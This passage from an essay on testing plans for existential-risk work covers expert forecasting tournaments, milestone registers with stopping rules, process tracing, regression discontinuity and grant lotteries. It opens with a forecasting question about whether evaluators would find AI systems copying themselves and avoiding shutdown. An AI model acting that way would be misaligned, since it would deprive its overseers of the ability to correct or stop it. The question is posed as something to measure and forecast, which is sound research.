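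One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The groups also mostly wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. By the end, the worried group's median had moved only to 20% and the sceptics' to 0.12%.

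This is discouraging for anyone trying to settle how large the danger is, but questions about a plan should be easier to answer. If a critic thinks customers will leave companies that screen their orders, a year of sales figures would be enough to check.

The exercise takes a lot of time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had done research jointly with their opponents. Most found it harder than their usual projects, though serious conflicts were rare. They seldom abandoned their original theory, but often understood the question better afterwards. All 29 came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

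### Dated milestones and a rule for stopping

Once the team and its critics have agreed on what to look for, the team can turn it into a register of milestones. Each entry needs a date, a probability and somebody outside the team to check it. Here is one for the biosecurity group, supposing that its grant starts in January 2027:

| Date | Milestone | Chance if the group reached the earlier ones | Who checks |
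|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | In a trial at two companies, the method catches 90% of disguised test fragments and raises under one false alarm per 1,000 real orders | 70% | A laboratory with no stake in the method |
| March 2028 | The trade association endorses the method | 60% | Anyone, from the association's website |
| March 2029 | Companies that handle 80% of all orders use it | 60% | An auditor with access to their order systems |
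| September 2029 | A test buyer orders 100 harmless imitation fragments, and fewer than ten arrive | 50% | The funder, which hires the buyer |

*Stopping rule: the funder ends the grant after the second miss, or at once if a reviewer finds that the work has made screening easier to evade.*

The group's own figures imply about a 13% chance of reaching all four milestones on time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5). That may be good enough for a cheap project, but the funder should know the odds before signing.

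A milestone is informative only if sound plans reach it more often than unsound ones. Publishing the paper would be a poor choice, since a competent group will probably publish whether or not its method is any use to companies. Good milestones still produce some false alarms, because sound plans run into bad luck. Suppose that a sound plan has an 80% chance of reaching each of four milestones and an unsound plan has a 30% chance, and that the results are independent:

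| Rule | Sound plans stopped | Unsound plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one miss | 59% | 99% |
| Stop after two misses | 18% | 92% |
| Stop after three misses | 3% | 65% |

Stopping after a single miss would end most of the sound plans. A funder that can tolerate some waste but doesn't want to lose a rare success might wait for three misses. If the failures would be dangerous as well as wasteful, the funder should stop sooner.

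The team and the funder need to agree on the rule before the work starts, since almost any missed target looks excusable afterwards. Someone outside the team should control the rule. AI companies wrote their own rules about when to pause, and some later loosened them.

A register takes a few days to write, and most of the effort goes into the checks. Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded dated predictions with probabilities for many of their grants, but the funder doesn't seem to have published stopping rules to go with them.

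### Outside evaluation and process tracing

A register can show that companies adopted the screening, but not whether they did so because of the group. To find out, a funder can hire outside evaluators, as two foundations did for their nuclear programmes. The MacArthur Foundation asked whether its theory of change was valid and whether events still gave it a chance to work, and left the field after discouraging answers. These evaluations can take a lot of work. The Hewlett Foundation's evaluators reviewed more than 700 grant documents in addition to conducting interviews. An evaluation counts against a plan if the evaluators can't see how the plan's results so far could lead to its final goal.

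Evaluators can make their reasoning stricter with process tracing, which looks for evidence that a cause would have left behind. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, so failing to find it greatly weakens the claim. Smoking-gun evidence would hardly ever exist unless the claim were true, so finding it strongly supports the claim. *Qualitative Methods* describes it as evidence that evaluators would "love to find". A single piece of evidence could serve both purposes, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely find one.

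Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, shows how to put numbers on this with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that the biosecurity group's paper caused the trade association to write its screening standard. The main alternative is that the association was responding to an upcoming law. If the paper was the cause, the committee that wrote the standard must have had a copy beforehand, and there is a 95% chance of finding a record of this in its files. But committees read many papers, so there is a 50% chance of finding such a record even if the paper made no difference.

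The evaluator also knows that the paper's list of test fragments contains a misprinted number. The chance that the committee copied the mistake is perhaps 30% if the paper shaped the standard, but about 1% if it didn't, even though the committee had the paper.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence before | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
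| The committee had the paper in time | 95% | 50% | 30% | 45% | 4% |
| The standard repeats the misprint | 30% | 1% | 45% | 96% | 37% |

Finding the record of the paper's arrival adds only 15 points to the evaluator's confidence in the claim, but its absence would nearly rule the claim out. Finding the misprint makes the evaluator almost sure, while not finding it changes little, since committees usually don't copy mistakes.

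People will mostly dispute the 1%. If an earlier government report had contained the same wrong number, the committee might have copied it from there. Raising the 1% to 5% cuts the final confidence from 96% to 83%. Befani warns that people who want a claim to be true tend to set this figure too low, because they forget or don't look for other explanations. A critic of the plan should therefore help choose the numbers.

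Even so, the formula corrects another common mistake, underrating evidence. Befani describes an experiment with two bags of balls, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Participants picked a bag without knowing which it was and drew 12 balls from it, returning each one before the next draw. Those who drew eight red balls and four blue ones put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 70% on average, when it was actually 97%.

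The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* says that process tracing can't measure the size of an effect, and that a finding about one case may not apply to others. It also says the full method takes considerable time and resources. Befani thinks it takes little more of either than an ordinary case study, though few evaluators know how to do it. Both could be right, since a careful case study already takes a long time.

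The method suits campaigns well because they rarely have a comparison group. Oxfam's *Effectiveness Review* used it in 2013 to assess a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana. Nobody seems to have published a numerical version of it for a project on existential risk.

### Applicants on either side of the line

A programme with many applicants can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just turned down. The two groups should be similar, so a gap between their later results is probably due to the programme. If results improve smoothly with applicants' scores and don't jump at the cut-off, that is a bad sign for the programme.

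Comparing similar cases can remove most of an apparent benefit. In 14 research-funding schemes in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early-career grant later won a more senior one, compared with 15% of those who missed out. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the original gap came from differences between the applicants.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes such a study for courses that train AI safety researchers. The programmes already have the application scores. An evaluator could find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision without a survey, mostly from public profiles. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another proper basis for using their data. The study would be inexpensive, but none of the 17 programmes in the audit has published one.

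These studies are small, so they can miss modest effects. With 50 people on each side of the admission line, a study has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 28 percentage points in employment, but detecting a gap of ten points would take about 390 on each side. The evaluator therefore suggests pooling several programmes. Rejected applicants may also join a rival course, in which case the comparison would show what one programme adds to the alternatives and could make the whole group of programmes look less useful than it is.

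Another weakness, a commenter pointed out, is that a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good. Registering the study in advance would make a bad result harder to hide.

### Drawing lots between similar applicants

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison. The funder first rejects weak proposals, then picks at random from the rest and tracks both winners and losers. If the losers do just as well, the grants made no difference. Before the draw, a funder of work on existential risk would also have to remove any project that might do harm.

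The Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants this way in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, with a plausible range from 33% fewer to 39% more, so the study found no clear benefit but couldn't rule out a sizeable gain or loss. The losers may also have found money elsewhere.

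The draw itself is inexpensive and can save reviewers time, but measuring its effects takes years. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says about 60% of applicants for its small research grants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too short to assess the results of grants that last up to two years. *The feasibility of RCTs and alternatives* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) explains that the cost of studying a lottery depends on which outcomes the funder wants to detect and how many applicants it has. Detecting a small effect on a rare outcome requires a very large draw.

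No funder of existential-risk work seems to have tried selecting applicants by lottery. When a commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants, MATS replied that advanced AI may be only a few years away and that it could not accept even slightly weaker fellows. That is a good argument against filling every place by lottery, but a much weaker one against using a lottery for the last few places, where the programme can barely tell the applicants apart.

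### A study of whether detailed plans work better

A lottery tests only whether a grant helped. To test whether a detailed plan helped, researchers could collect plans written at least five years ago and remove the names and anything that reveals what happened next. Two raters would then score each plan for detail, for example by counting its steps, dates, named partners and stated assumptions. Separate assessors, who had not seen the plans, would score what each project achieved and how much of it would have happened anyway. Both groups would use scales the researchers had published beforehand.

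The number of plans needed depends on how strong a link the researchers want to be able to detect. For a correlation of r, the usual approximation is:

number of plans = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(r)]² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of meeting that threshold if the correlation is real. Applying arctanh to a correlation makes its sampling error nearly the same size whatever the correlation's value. For a correlation of 0.2, arctanh(r) is 0.203, and the study needs about 194 plans. For 0.11, roughly the correlation in business studies with more than one source of data, it needs about 650.

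A study needs more plans if the scoring is imprecise. If the ratings of detail and of results each have a reliability of 0.7 (1 would mean no random error), a true correlation of 0.2 will look like 0.14, and the study will need about 400 plans. MacArthur and Hewlett made 356 nuclear grants, but those grants belonged to only two strategies and shared the same political climate, so they would count as far fewer independent cases. Researchers would need plans from several funders and fields. If scoring each plan and its results took 24 hours in total, 194 plans would take one person about two and a half years.

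Studying only funded plans could also distort the answer. Suppose a foundation accepts vague plans only from excellent teams. The vague plans it funds will then tend to have better teams than the detailed ones, which could hide a real benefit of detailed planning. The researchers should therefore include rejected projects that went ahead with other funding.

Even a perfect archive with blind scoring couldn't separate the effect of the plan from the ability of the team. To find out whether planning itself helps, a funder would have to choose at random which grantees get help with planning. It could select its grantees as usual, then randomly assign some to a coach who helps them add detail, some to a coach who helps them test their assumptions, and the rest to the same number of hours on something unrelated, such as bookkeeping. The trials with start-up founders used random assignment in a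 similar way, but they didn't test detail separately.

If coaching raised the share of successful projects from 30% to 50%, about 90 teams in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 355 in each group. If only half the coached teams acted on the advice, the average effect would halve and the number of teams needed would roughly quadruple. One funder would struggle to find that many teams, but several could run the trial together over a few years.

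### What the tests can miss

Teams can reach a milestone without making the progress it is meant to show. Companies could switch on the screening software to please the association and then ignore its alarms. The test purchases guard against this, as long as nobody warns the companies. Funders can also make milestones harder to game by choosing some checks at random after the work has begun.

A harder problem is that planners may reach their milestones honestly without lowering the risk. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between a plan's level of detail and reaching its milestones, and 0.5 between reaching milestones and lowering the risk. The correlation between detail and lowering the risk could still be anything from about −0.75 to 0.95. Without a separate argument connecting the milestones to the risk, even a large study could favour the wrong plans.

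Secrecy hides both successes and failures. A group that quietly persuades a government to close a dangerous laboratory may be unable to say so. A funder could let an independent assessor see the private evidence and publish only a rating. The funder would have to do this for every project, because otherwise it would choose the ones that went well.

Rare successes are the hardest to study. If 1% of vague plans and 2% of detailed ones produce an enormous success, detail doubles the chance of the outcome that matters most. Yet a study of 194 plans, half of each kind, would find only about three such successes on average. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 plans of each kind.

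Failed projects can also be useful. The Austrian Science Fund has a programme for risky research that uses a lottery in its final stage. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of the grant holders missed their original objectives. Some of those projects still produced new methods or collaborations, which funders seldom count. A team should be able to claim credit for such results, but an evaluator should ask what others have done with them, because otherwise a team could present any failure as a lesson learned.

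### Would testing favour whatever is easy to measure?

Some people fear that these tests would move money from important work to work that is easier to measure. A funder that wanted clear results would find it easier to pay for asteroid surveys than for diplomacy. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly argue that AI researchers would neglect the indirect causes of accidents if they had to connect their work directly to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many such causes, including a poor safety culture and the high cost of safety features.

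The danger is real, particularly when a few overworked grantmakers have to compare hundreds of proposals, but most of the tests don't require a number. A group that wants to improve safety culture in AI companies can say which staff should behave differently and how, such as by reporting faults they used to ignore. An investigator can then look for those reports. If the group can't describe any observable change, the funder has little reason to prefer it to another group with equally good intentions.

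Funders can also set money aside for ideas that nobody can test yet. The Austrian programme gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years and tells applicants that it accepts failure. Vingre found that citations varied more among its projects than among conventionally funded ones, as one would expect if the programme were taking risks. Researchers also felt less pressure to make their work look predictable, though they still had to show that the idea was plausible. For existential risk, such a reserve would need a stricter entry test, because even a small grant can fund a project that does harm.
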